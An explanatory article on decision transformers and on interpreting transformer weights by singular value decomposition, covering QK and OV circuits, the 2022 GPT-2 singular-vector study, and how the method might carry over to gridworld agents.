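# Interpreting decision transformers by decomposing their weight matrices

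## Decision transformers and the matrices inside them

A decision transformer is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a character in a game or a simulated robot. It predicts the agent's next action from a record of what has happened so far and the amount of reward the agent should still collect. It has the same architecture as the transformers behind language models, but with states and actions in place of words. Both kinds of model store what they learn during training in large matrices of unlabeled numbers, called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation these weights perform. One of their tools is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra that splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Researchers tried it on the weights of the language model GPT-2 in 2022, and others soon applied it to decision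 transformers.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward rₜ. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as a few squares of a game board, and this part is called an observation. The whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

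In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of trajectories that other policies produced, good or bad, and never interacts with the environment during training. This suits robotics and medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but it is harder. Most offline methods estimate a value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and then favour actions with high values. The estimate can be far too high for actions that are missing from the data, and the agent cannot correct it by trying them. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method of this kind, therefore pushes down the values of actions outside the data.

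### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the value function and treated control as sequence prediction. Their central device is the return-to-go (RTG), the reward still to come in the episode:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

For a recorded trajectory anyone can compute this number at every step, because the rest of the episode is already there. Each trajectory becomes a repeating triple,

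R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

and a transformer of the GPT type learns to predict the actions in it. Bad trajectories are usable too. A clumsy episode is a perfectly correct example of how an agent behaves when it is about to collect little reward, and the low return-to-go marks it as one.

The model takes in the last K time steps as 3K tokens (items of the sequence), three per step. Each of the three kinds of token has its own linear layer, which turns the raw input into a vector of fixed width (128 numbers in the original experiments). Images go through a convolutional network instead. The model then adds a learned vector for the time step, which is the same for all three tokens of that step. The transformer's layers process the tokens under a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the action aₜ at the position of the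 state token sₜ, where the return-to-go and state of step t are available but the action is not.

The training loss compares this prediction with the recorded action. If the actions form a short list, such as forward, left and right, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the squared difference. Either way, the loss is averaged over time steps. Reward enters only through the input, so the loss does not favour high returns.

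At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the user chooses the first return-to-go. If the user requests 10 and the model's first action earns a reward of 3, the next return-to-go is 7. The model then uses this value and the new state to pick its next action, and the process repeats until the episode ends. A lower request should make the model play worse, so one set of weights can act as a range of policies. Choosing the request takes some trial and error. Chen and colleagues requested between one and five times the best return in the dataset for Atari games, but only half of expert performance for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because that worked better.

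A toy problem from the same paper shows how the scheme can improve on its data. Chen and colleagues recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a graph with 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal. They trained a model on these walks and steered it towards high returns, and it produced paths close to the shortest possible. Of the paths it generated, 15.8% appeared in no training walk; the model had combined pieces of several walks.

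Studies disagree about how closely a decision transformer's achieved return follows the requested one. Chen and colleagues found the two highly correlated on every task they tried, and nearly identical on some, including HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several decision transformer variants over a range of targets and found large gaps. On HalfCheetah, changing the requested return had almost no effect. The range of returns in the training data may explain some of the difference, since a model trained only on similar returns gains little by distinguishing them. The disagreement matters for interpretability because a model whose behaviour does not depend on its return-to-go may have no mechanism linking the two. Joseph, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, accordingly plotted achieved against requested returns for a small gridworld model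 before analysing its weights.

### Return conditioning in 2025 and 2026

The plain decision transformer is now a less competitive way to get the highest score. Chen and colleagues found that on simulated-robot tasks, simply imitating the best tenth of the data did as well as their model (56.7 against 56.1 points on average), though it did far worse on Atari games, where data were scarce. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept the trajectories with the top 10% of returns and trained a small feed-forward network to imitate them. On locomotion data whose reward arrives only at the end of the episode, this network beat the decision transformer on 7 of 9 datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time.

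*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) reports a more mixed result on a four-legged walking robot. With sparse rewards and a blend of mediocre and expert data, the decision transformer scored 120.6 against 103.4 for CQL. With frequent rewards on the same blend, it fell to 90.2 and CQL rose to 107.0. Two older criticisms also still apply: in a random environment, a high return may reflect luck instead of skill, and despite the toy graph example, the models are poor at stitching, which means joining good stretches from different mediocre trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stitching as the central limitation of the family.

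Researchers are still revising the design, and much of their work concerns the return-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, pointed out that successive returns-to-go differ only by rewards the agent has already received, so in theory the latest one suffices. They removed the returns from the sequence and used the latest one to rescale and shift the transformer's final vector. The same group's *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the return into the state vectors. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, replaced the return with a predicted representation of the future, because very different futures can add up to the same return. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, added a long-term memory that spans 20 times the model's context window.

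*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closely related to return conditioning on real robots. It gives a large robot model a binary input that indicates whether an action was better than a separate value function had predicted. One of the robots then made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

The newer designs change where the requested return enters the model, which matters for interpretation. In the original layout, which Joseph's gridworld model keeps, the return is a token like any other, and attention has to carry its content to the position where the model predicts the action. In the January 2026 design by Wang and colleagues, no attention head receives the return.

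### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) rewrites the transformer in an equivalent form that makes its weights easier to study. The paper is about language models, but the algebra also applies to GPT-style decision transformers.

At every token position runs a vector, the residual stream, of width d_model. It begins as the token's embedding x₀. Each layer reads from it through linear maps and adds its own output back in, so at the end

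x_final = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2) + …

A decision transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. An input matrix W_in turns the stream into a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), a nonlinear function acts on each number, and an output matrix W_out maps the list back to the stream.

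The unembedding, applied after the last layer, is a matrix with one row w_a for each possible action a. The dot product w_a · x_final is the logit of that action, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because x_final is a sum, each logit is also a sum, so we can calculate how much a particular head added to the logit for "turn left". In a model with continuous actions, the last matrix outputs the action itself instead of logits.

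Layer normalisation complicates this picture because it rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues set it aside, since everything except that factor can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. Joseph removed it from the gridworld model to keep the analysis as linear as possible.

In a decision transformer with the original layout, the state token's residual stream initially contains no information about the current return-to-go. Only attention heads move information between positions, so within a single forward pass the return token can affect the action only through a head.

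### Two matrices for each attention head

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have d_head rows and d_model columns, and they shrink the stream to short vectors: a query W_Q xᵢ for the receiving position i, and a key W_K xⱼ and a value W_V xⱼ for each position j that it can draw on. W_O has d_model rows and d_head columns and maps back up to full width. How strongly position i attends to position j depends on the dot product of query and key:

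(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The query and key matrices act only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This is the matrix of the QK circuit, which decides where the head attends. Standard code also divides the score by √d_head, which changes the scale of the matrix and none of its directions. A softmax then converts the scores for position i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights and applies W_O:

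W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

W_O and W_V also matter only through their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, the matrix of the OV circuit. This matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. When the attention weights Aᵢⱼ are fixed, the head is a linear map.

It makes sense to study the products rather than the four separate matrices because the separate matrices contain arbitrary choices that cancel in the products. For any invertible d_head by d_head matrix B, replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ changes both matrices, but the head behaves identically because W_O B⁻¹BW_V = W_O W_V. A similar change to W_Q and W_K leaves W_QK the same.

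Both products are d_model by d_model matrices, but their rank can't exceed d_head because the input has to pass through a vector of d_head numbers. The rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. The original Atari models have width 128 and eight heads, so d_head is 16 under the usual equal split. Each of their OV matrices has 16,384 entries but a rank of at most 16. The original models for simulated robots have a single head that spans all 128 dimensions, so d_head places no extra limit on the rank.

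The OV matrix has an especially simple effect when the head attends to the return token. In a model like Joseph's, without layer normalisation, the embedding of that token is a fixed vector w times the requested return R̂, plus a part that does not depend on R̂. A first-layer head that gives the token attention weight A thus adds A · R̂ · W_OV w to the state token's residual stream, along with a term for the remaining part. The direction W_OV w is the same for every requested return, but the amount added along it varies with R̂ and with A, which can also depend on R̂ through the QK circuit.

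### Singular value decomposition

Sixteen thousand entries are still too many to read one by one. SVD writes any matrix M as a sum

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ

where r is the rank. The strengths sᵢ, called singular values, are positive and in decreasing order. The vectors vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors uᵢ. Applied to an input x, the sum becomes

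Mx = s₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + s₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by sᵢ, and outputs that multiple of uᵢ. So vᵢ is the reading direction and uᵢ is the writing direction. Textbooks call uᵢ the left singular vector and vᵢ the right, but much code stores activations as rows and computes xM, so the left singular vector reads and the right one writes. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explanatory post for interpretability researchers, compares each term to a neuron with an input and an output direction. Unlike neurons, the terms have no nonlinearity, and their input directions are always perpendicular to each other, as are their output directions.

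For an OV matrix, both directions lie in the residual stream. A QK matrix produces a score instead of a vector, and its terms take the form sₖ(uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ). Both uₖ and vₖ are reading directions, with uₖ applied at the position that attends and vₖ at the position it attends to. A term raises the score when its two dot products have the same sign. In a feed-forward layer, a nonlinearity separates W_in from W_out, so each matrix needs its own decomposition. The reading directions of W_in and the writing directions of W_out lie in the residual stream, and the other direction in each pair is a pattern over neurons.

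A small case can be done by hand. Let M have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The reading directions are the eigenvectors of MᵀM, the vectors that MᵀM stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Here MᵀM has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It sends (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5), so the eigenvalues are 45 and 5. This gives

s₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, v₁ = (1, 1)/√2

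s₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

The writing directions follow from uᵢ = Mvᵢ/sᵢ, which gives u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. They are perpendicular, as they should be. The first term, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the second, s₂u₂v₂ᵀ, has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two terms add up to M.

Truncation keeps only the k largest terms. By the Eckart–Young theorem, their sum is the best approximation to M of rank k or less, where the error is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. In the example, the squared entries of M add up to 50. The first term accounts for 45 of that, or 90%, so dropping the second leaves an error of s₂² = 5.

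That 90% depends only on the matrix, not on the inputs it receives. For the input (1, 1), the truncated matrix gives (3, 9), the same as M. For (1, −1), it gives zero, where M gives (3, −1). If a model's residual stream varied mostly along (1, −1), the "small" term would account for nearly all the variation in the output. A large singular value therefore indicates what a matrix can amplify, but is only weak evidence of what the model uses.

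SVD suits transformers because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that these coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same behaviour. Such a rotation leaves the singular values of an OV matrix unchanged and rotates its singular vectors along with the stream. The decomposition is not quite unique. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together changes nothing, and when two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair in the plane they share will serve. SVD also always produces perpendicular vectors, even if the features a model has learned are not perpendicular. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a single term means anything to a person. For GPT-2, these began with projecting singular vectors onto words.

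### Relation to principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of n vectors varies most. It takes the SVD of a matrix whose rows are the vectors with their mean subtracted. The vᵢ are the principal components, and sᵢ²/n is the variance along each (some conventions divide by n − 1).

Centring can change the result considerably. The rows of the example, (3, 0) and (4, 5), treated as two data points, have mean (3.5, 2.5). Subtracting it leaves (−0.5, −2.5) and (0.5, 2.5). PCA then finds a single component, along (1, 5), whereas the first reading direction of the uncentred matrix lies along (1, 1).

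Interpretability researchers usually run PCA on activations, the vectors that appear in the stream as a model plays, so the components depend on which situations were sampled. SVD of a weight matrix needs no episodes and covers every input the matrix could receive, including those that never occur in play.

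## 2022: singular vectors of language-model weights

In GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a singular vector in the residual stream is a list of 1,024 numbers. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the vector means anything. A language model's unembedding has one row for every word in the vocabulary, so researchers can use it to translate such a vector into words. During 2022, interpretability researchers used the unembedding to interpret single neurons, then whole weight matrices, and finally singular vectors.

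### Reading weights through the vocabulary

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a transformer's unembedding after an intermediate layer to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there. This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream. The same method works on any weight vector as wide as the residual stream. One takes the vector's dot product with each word's row of the unembedding matrix, and the words with the highest dot products are a clue to what the vector represents.

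Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for feed-forward layers. Neuron i of such a layer has an activation mᵢ, which depends on the text, and an output vector oᵢ, which is a column of W_out. Biases aside, the layer adds

m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + m₃o₃ + …

to the stream. If w_coffee is the unembedding row for "coffee", neuron i directly adds mᵢ(w_coffee · oᵢ) to the logit of that word. The dot product is the same for every text, so one can rank all 50,257 entries of GPT-2's vocabulary by it without running the model. (The entries are tokens, which include word fragments and punctuation marks as well as words.) For one GPT-2 neuron, the top entries included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

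To find out how common such lists are, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look through the top 30 words for each of 120 GPT-2 neurons and describe any pattern that at least four words shared. The students fitted 37% of the words into some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people find some order even in meaningless lists. For patterns of meaning alone, such as mammals, the figures were 24.9% and 4%. The team also cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by turning up just ten of GPT-2's vectors.

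*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to every weight matrix, including those of attention heads. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed and unembed words, so for any two words a and b, w_bᵀ W_OV w_a measures how much a head raises the logit of b when it attends to a. Likewise, w_aᵀ W_QK w_b measures how strongly a attends to b. Each head has about 2.5 billion such pairs, and Dar and colleagues read the top 50. In GPT-2 medium, they found heads that paired words by gender, geography or spelling. They picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples show that readable heads exist, but not how common they are.

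Dar and colleagues also ran the model on 60 film reviews. The top words of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with the top words of the residual stream at the same point than with those at a randomly chosen point. This suggests that the word lists reflect something the model computes.

They also split each head's OV matrix into 64 simple terms, each built from a row of W_V and the matching column of W_O. But these terms depend on the particular W_V and W_O, and many different pairs give the same product W_OV. SVD avoids this problem because it works on the product itself.

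### From neurons to singular vectors

Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought that single neurons were the wrong unit to interpret. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, it has to spread each feature over several neurons, and each neuron then responds to several unrelated things. Most GPT-2 neurons looked like this to them, and they considered the interpretable examples in earlier work cherry-picked. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, they instead studied the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly.

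Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a weight matrix: the OV matrix of one attention head, or the input or output matrix of one feed-forward layer.
2. Compute its SVD and order the terms by singular value.
3. From each term, take the vector that lies in the residual stream. For W_in this is the reading direction and for W_out the writing direction. For an OV matrix both qualify, and Millidge and Black typically used the right singular vector, which is the writing direction when activations are rows.
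4. Multiply this vector by the unembedding to get a score for every word.
5. Sort the words by score and read the top of the list.

If we ignore layer normalisation, one unit of output along a writing direction u adds the score w_fire · u directly to the logit of "fire". For a reading direction, the score measures how strongly the embedding of "fire" would activate that direction, because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds words with the same vectors.

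### What the word lists contained

The clearest lists came from attention heads in the late layers of GPT-2 medium. In head 10 of layer 22, the second direction gave words about writing, the third and fourth words about recording, the fifth and sixth journals and newspapers, and the seventh social media, especially Twitter. A head in layer 19 covered law, with separate directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Other heads had no common theme. Head 3 of layer 22 had clear directions for unrelated topics, including cold weather, rain, killing and dogs. Head 2 of the same layer produced some punctuation patterns and several lists that made no sense to Millidge and Black.

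The first direction, which has the largest singular value, was almost always uninformative. It had the most frequent words in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other. Davis Brown, who had studied the SVD of image networks with colleagues, said the top direction was systematically harder to interpret there too. In the image network VGG-16, Brown found that it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, a texture that many kinds of image share. The size of a singular value was thus a poor guide to how informative its direction was.

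Unlike a typical head, a single feed-forward matrix could cover politics, online business and much else, with no overall theme. Its readable directions also continued further down the list. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has at most 64 directions, and the last ones were often unreadable. The feed-forward matrices have up to 1,024, and Millidge and Black found readable directions past the fiftieth, but few beyond the hundredth.

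Readable directions were most common in about layers 15 to 22 of the 24, while at layer 5 most directions were not readable. The readable directions in early layers often matched surface features, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers or word fragments. The method may account for some of this decline, because it applies the final unembedding directly to vectors from early layers, which may be in a form that only later layers can use.

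### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black estimated that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable. They also made two systematic counts on feed-forward layers.

For the first count, they examined 40 directions in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 feed-forward layers, 960 in total. This took about six hours, or some 20 seconds per direction. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top words fitted one meaning. (The headline estimate is also 70 to 80%, but it is a separate figure.) They rejected directions that clearly mixed several topics and most doubtful cases.

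The share of accepted directions rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the first direction failed, the middle ones did best, and the later ones did worse. Millidge and Black suggested that the network either leaves these weaker directions unused or uses them for regularities that people don't recognise. Later evidence favours the second explanation. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares the singular values of pretrained transformers with those expected from random matrices. Both the smallest and the largest values deviate from the random pattern, and the singular vectors of the deviating values overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the model's activations.

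Labelling the attention heads by hand would have taken too long, about 100 hours for 19,200 directions (fifty in each of 384 heads). Millidge and Black also wanted to show that labelling could be automated, so they made their second count with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. In one prompt, they gave GPT-3 the top words of a direction and asked what most of them had in common. They included several worked examples, most of them lists without a theme, because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for such lists. In a second prompt, the verifier, they gave the list and the proposed theme and asked whether the theme was correct. They counted a direction as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a theme and the verifier accepted it.

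This count covered the first 30 directions of the feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable directions often rose from 40 or 50% in early layers to 80 or 90% in late ones. It averaged about 70 to 80% across layers.

The human and GPT-3 counts differ on which directions are readable. The share that GPT-3 labelled readable shows no inverted U and stays roughly level from the first direction to the thirtieth. Millidge and Black called this "a major inconsistency". Their prompt may have caused part of it. Its first worked example is a list of very common words and punctuation marks, beginning with "the", and the sample answer is "most of these words are prepositions". The first direction of a matrix typically produces this kind of list, so the prompt gave GPT-3 an example of accepting what the human labellers had rejected.

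The exact percentages are not very reliable. The human labellers had invented the method, and they found their own labels debatable. They checked GPT-3 only against known examples and thought it still found meaning too readily, even with the verifier. The percentages also can't be compared with those of Geva and colleagues, who counted words that fitted a pattern, whereas Millidge and Black counted whole directions.

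As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers and saw no themes. This is good evidence that the unembedding doesn't make every direction readable. The control leaves open whether singular vectors are more readable than other directions in the same trained matrix. If everything a head writes concerns journalism, a random mixture of its singular vectors may also give a list of words about journalism. A harder test would compare the singular vectors with such mixtures.

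### Fire and ice

Every direction u has two ends, since the words that score lowest for u score highest for −u. In head 3 of layer 22, Millidge and Black found a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

In an invented example, u = (0.6, 0.8), and the unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "fire", (−1, −1) for "ice" and (0.8, −0.6) for "table". The scores are 1.4, −1.4 and 0. If the head adds 2u to the stream, the logit of "fire" rises by 2.8 and that of "ice" falls by 2.8. Adding −2u does the reverse, and the logit of "table" doesn't change in either case.

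Millidge and Black acknowledged that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so it is also arbitrary which end of such a direction, "fire" or "ice", counts as positive. They pointed out that both ends exist either way and can carry separate information. The matrix also determines how reading and writing ends pair up. An input along v produces an output along u, and an input along −v produces one along −u, whichever signs the software returns. A full description of a direction therefore needs both ends and their pairing.

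Using both ends of a singular vector doubles the number of topics that a matrix can hold, but the head cannot write towards both ends at once. Millidge and Black thought that opposites like fire and ice would interfere little, since both seldom appear in the same text. More often, though, the two ends held related topics, such as hearing and listening. Millidge and Black guessed that the activations in the residual stream contain the same opposed pairs, but had not tested this.

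### Deleting a direction

Readable words alone don't show that a direction affects the model's output. Millidge and Black therefore removed single directions from the weights. To delete term i from a matrix M, one subtracts it:

M̂ = M − sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

This is a rank-one edit, because the subtracted matrix has rank 1, and it leaves all other terms unchanged. After deleting the first term of the earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the input (1, 1) gives zero, while (1, −1) still gives (3, −1). The edit needs no training, whereas ROME, another 2022 method for editing language models, must find its change by optimisation.

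The direct effect on a logit is easy to work out. When a head attends to position j with weight A, term i of its OV matrix adds

A · sᵢ (vᵢ · xⱼ)(w_fire · uᵢ)

to the logit of "fire". Deleting the term removes this amount, so "fire" becomes less likely if the amount was positive and more likely if it was negative.

Millidge and Black tested this on a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. Deleting the fire direction of head 3 in layer 22 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did. Deleting a direction they had labelled "ice" raised it. Both results fit the formula and show that the labels had some predictive value, though only for one word in one head.

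Deleting a single term rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because each logit is a sum of contributions from all layers. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads with up to 64 terms each, or up to 24,576 attention terms, and the feed-forward layers add more. Many of these terms can promote "fire", but the edit removes only one. Millidge and Black concluded that a reliable edit would have to delete many directions together, and they did not yet have a method for choosing them. Deleting a term also removes both of its ends, so if "fire" and "ice" share a term, the edit removes both.

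They did have a way to search for directions by topic. The search turned a few query words into a vector, compared it with every singular vector by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1), and kept matches above 0.15. It lost a good deal of information. Even when the query consisted of a direction's own top words, the similarity was only about 0.5.

### The failure on QK matrices

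The method was much less successful with QK matrices, which determine where a head attends. Millidge and Black hypothesized that these matrices deal with syntax more than with meaning. They gave the example of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If the current word has occurred earlier, an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier occurrence. It does this for any word, so its weights have no topic that a word list could reveal.

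This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Dar and colleagues had also found readable patterns in some hand-picked QK matrices, but they looked for pairs of words with high scores, whereas the SVD method lists words for one direction at a time. Each term of a QK matrix has one reading direction for each of two positions, so a list based on only one direction misses half of the comparison.

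### Nearly equal singular values

One reader raised a mathematical objection in the comments on Millidge and Black's post. If two terms have the same singular value s, their sum is

s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)

Rotating u₁ and u₂ by any angle within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves the sum unchanged. If u₁ gives words about politics and u₂ gives words about sport, two mixtures of politics and sport would be equally correct, and the software might return either pair.

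Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained weights, but near ties cause similar trouble. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns the vectors by about 32 degrees. The same change to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns them by only 0.3 degrees. Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the documentation for a standard linear algebra library, gives the general rule that the possible error in a singular vector grows as the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one shrinks.

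The reader was concerned because almost all singular values in the post's plot for one OV matrix appeared to be either about 10 or about 0. According to the reply, the plot was misleading because the sudden drop after the 64th value made the values before it look flat. A corrected plot showed the first 64 values falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

That only partly answers the objection. If the values start near 10, each is on average about 4% smaller than the one before. The vectors are then well defined for the current matrix, but a modest change to the weights, such as some further training, could still mix neighbouring ones. Users have also had trouble reproducing the results. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a later tool that applies the method to OV and feed-forward matrices, comes with a warning that numerical instability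 makes its output differ between devices and that the library's default settings do not replicate the post very well.

Near ties between singular values may also have contributed to the failure on QK matrices. A head that matches every word with its earlier copies equally well would have a QK matrix with many nearly equal singular values. Its singular vectors would therefore be almost arbitrary mixtures, even though the head does something simple.

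### Singular vectors of word counts

Another commenter questioned whether readable directions reveal anything about a model's processing. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) applied SVD to a large table with a row for each term and a column for each document, and used the resulting 100 or so perpendicular factors to improve document search. According to the commenter, the factors of such tables are also interpretable, at least after a further rotation, and sometimes have opposite meanings at their two ends. Because a table of word counts does no processing, a readable direction in GPT-2 might show only that the weights encode which words tend to occur together.

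The commenter also offered a friendlier interpretation, in which much of what people call semantic processing is simple statistical association. The vague clusters in GPT-2's early layers might correspond to latent semantic analysis, and the later layers might capture relationships that word counts miss. The commenter said one could test this.

The random-matrix control answers part of the objection. GPT-2's unembedding presumably reflects word co-occurrence too, but random directions projected through it showed no themes. The trained matrices must therefore contribute something, though they could do this simply by aligning with the main axes of word co-occurrence.

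Theoretical work has since made such an alignment more plausible. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Karkada and colleagues that word-embedding models learn the dominant directions of a normalised co-occurrence table. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly argues that models trained to predict the next word learn the SVD factors of a table of which words can follow which contexts, even though nobody computes an SVD. If so, the objection also helps to explain why readable directions exist. But these results concern how models represent words and contexts, not what a particular attention head does with those representations.

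### Work on singular vectors since 2022

Researchers still use the method, although GPT-2 and the GPT-3 labeller are now old models. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found directions in OV matrices that raise or lower the logits of particular words, including words marked for gender or number. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply it to feed-forward layers to find features with less compute than training a second network would take.

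Other researchers have tested whether singular vectors are the directions that a model uses, or have replaced SVD with learned decompositions. These can return more directions than the rank of a matrix, and the directions need not be perpendicular. Decomposing parts of a matrix may also work better than decomposing the whole. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cut the output matrices of Google's Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. In almost every layer, these directions captured more of the layer's output on real text than the same number of directions from the whole matrix.

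## Reading singular vectors when the model has no words

The GPT-2 studies of 2022 relied on a large vocabulary to interpret singular vectors. A decision transformer that plays a gridworld, a game on a small board of squares, may have only seven outputs, and neither its outputs nor its inputs are words. Its singular vectors are just as easy to compute, but there is no vocabulary to compare them with.

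Nobody appears to have published an SVD of a decision transformer's attention or feed-forward weights. Researchers have borrowed the surrounding framework from work on language models, mainly the QK and OV circuits and the projection of vectors onto the outputs. Joseph applied these to the one-layer gridworld model in early 2023 and later that year introduced a three-layer model, MemoryDT, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. The sequel, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), comes closest to an SVD of weights by running PCA on groups of the model's input embeddings, but it leaves the matrices that process those embeddings for later work. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that researchers have fewer tools for decision transformers than for language models, and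 it analyzes attention scores.

The software has the same gap. The SVD tool in TransformerLens has no option for QK matrices, and its example code prints lists of words. Joseph's library for gridworld decision transformers builds on TransformerLens, so the tool could probably be adapted to those models, but the library's documentation doesn't mention an SVD function. *DT-Circuits* (sadhumitha-s, 2026), a newer toolkit for decision transformers, offers logit attribution, several kinds of causal intervention and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into simpler features), but it doesn't list weight decomposition either.

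A procedure for decision transformers therefore has to come from the algebra, and how well it would work on a trained model is an open question.

### What replaces the vocabulary

For GPT-2, the same word list can be used to interpret both reading and writing directions, but a decision transformer needs two lists. The list for writing directions is the unembedding, which has one row w_a per action. The list for reading directions contains every vector that can enter the residual stream at the model's input.

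In MemoryDT, whose stream is 256 numbers wide, the input list has about 990 entries. The agent sees a 7 by 7 grid, and 20 yes-or-no values for each square record the type of object, its colour and its state (whether a door is open, for example). Each of these 980 values has its own learned vector, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors whose values are "yes". The seven actions and a padding symbol add eight more vectors. The return-to-go has a single vector r, which the model multiplies by the requested return. The vectors for the time steps also belong on the list.

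We can interpret a reading direction v by taking its dot product with each of these vectors. The 980 observation scores can be drawn as pictures of the board, one grid per object or colour, with each square shaded by its score. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* calls such a picture a feature map. The return has only one score, v · r, so it doesn't need a picture.

Each square contains exactly one type of object (an empty square counts as a type). Adding the same vector to all the object vectors of one square would therefore add the same constant to every observation, which would not help distinguish between them. So the difference between the scores for a key and a ball on the same square matters more than either score alone.

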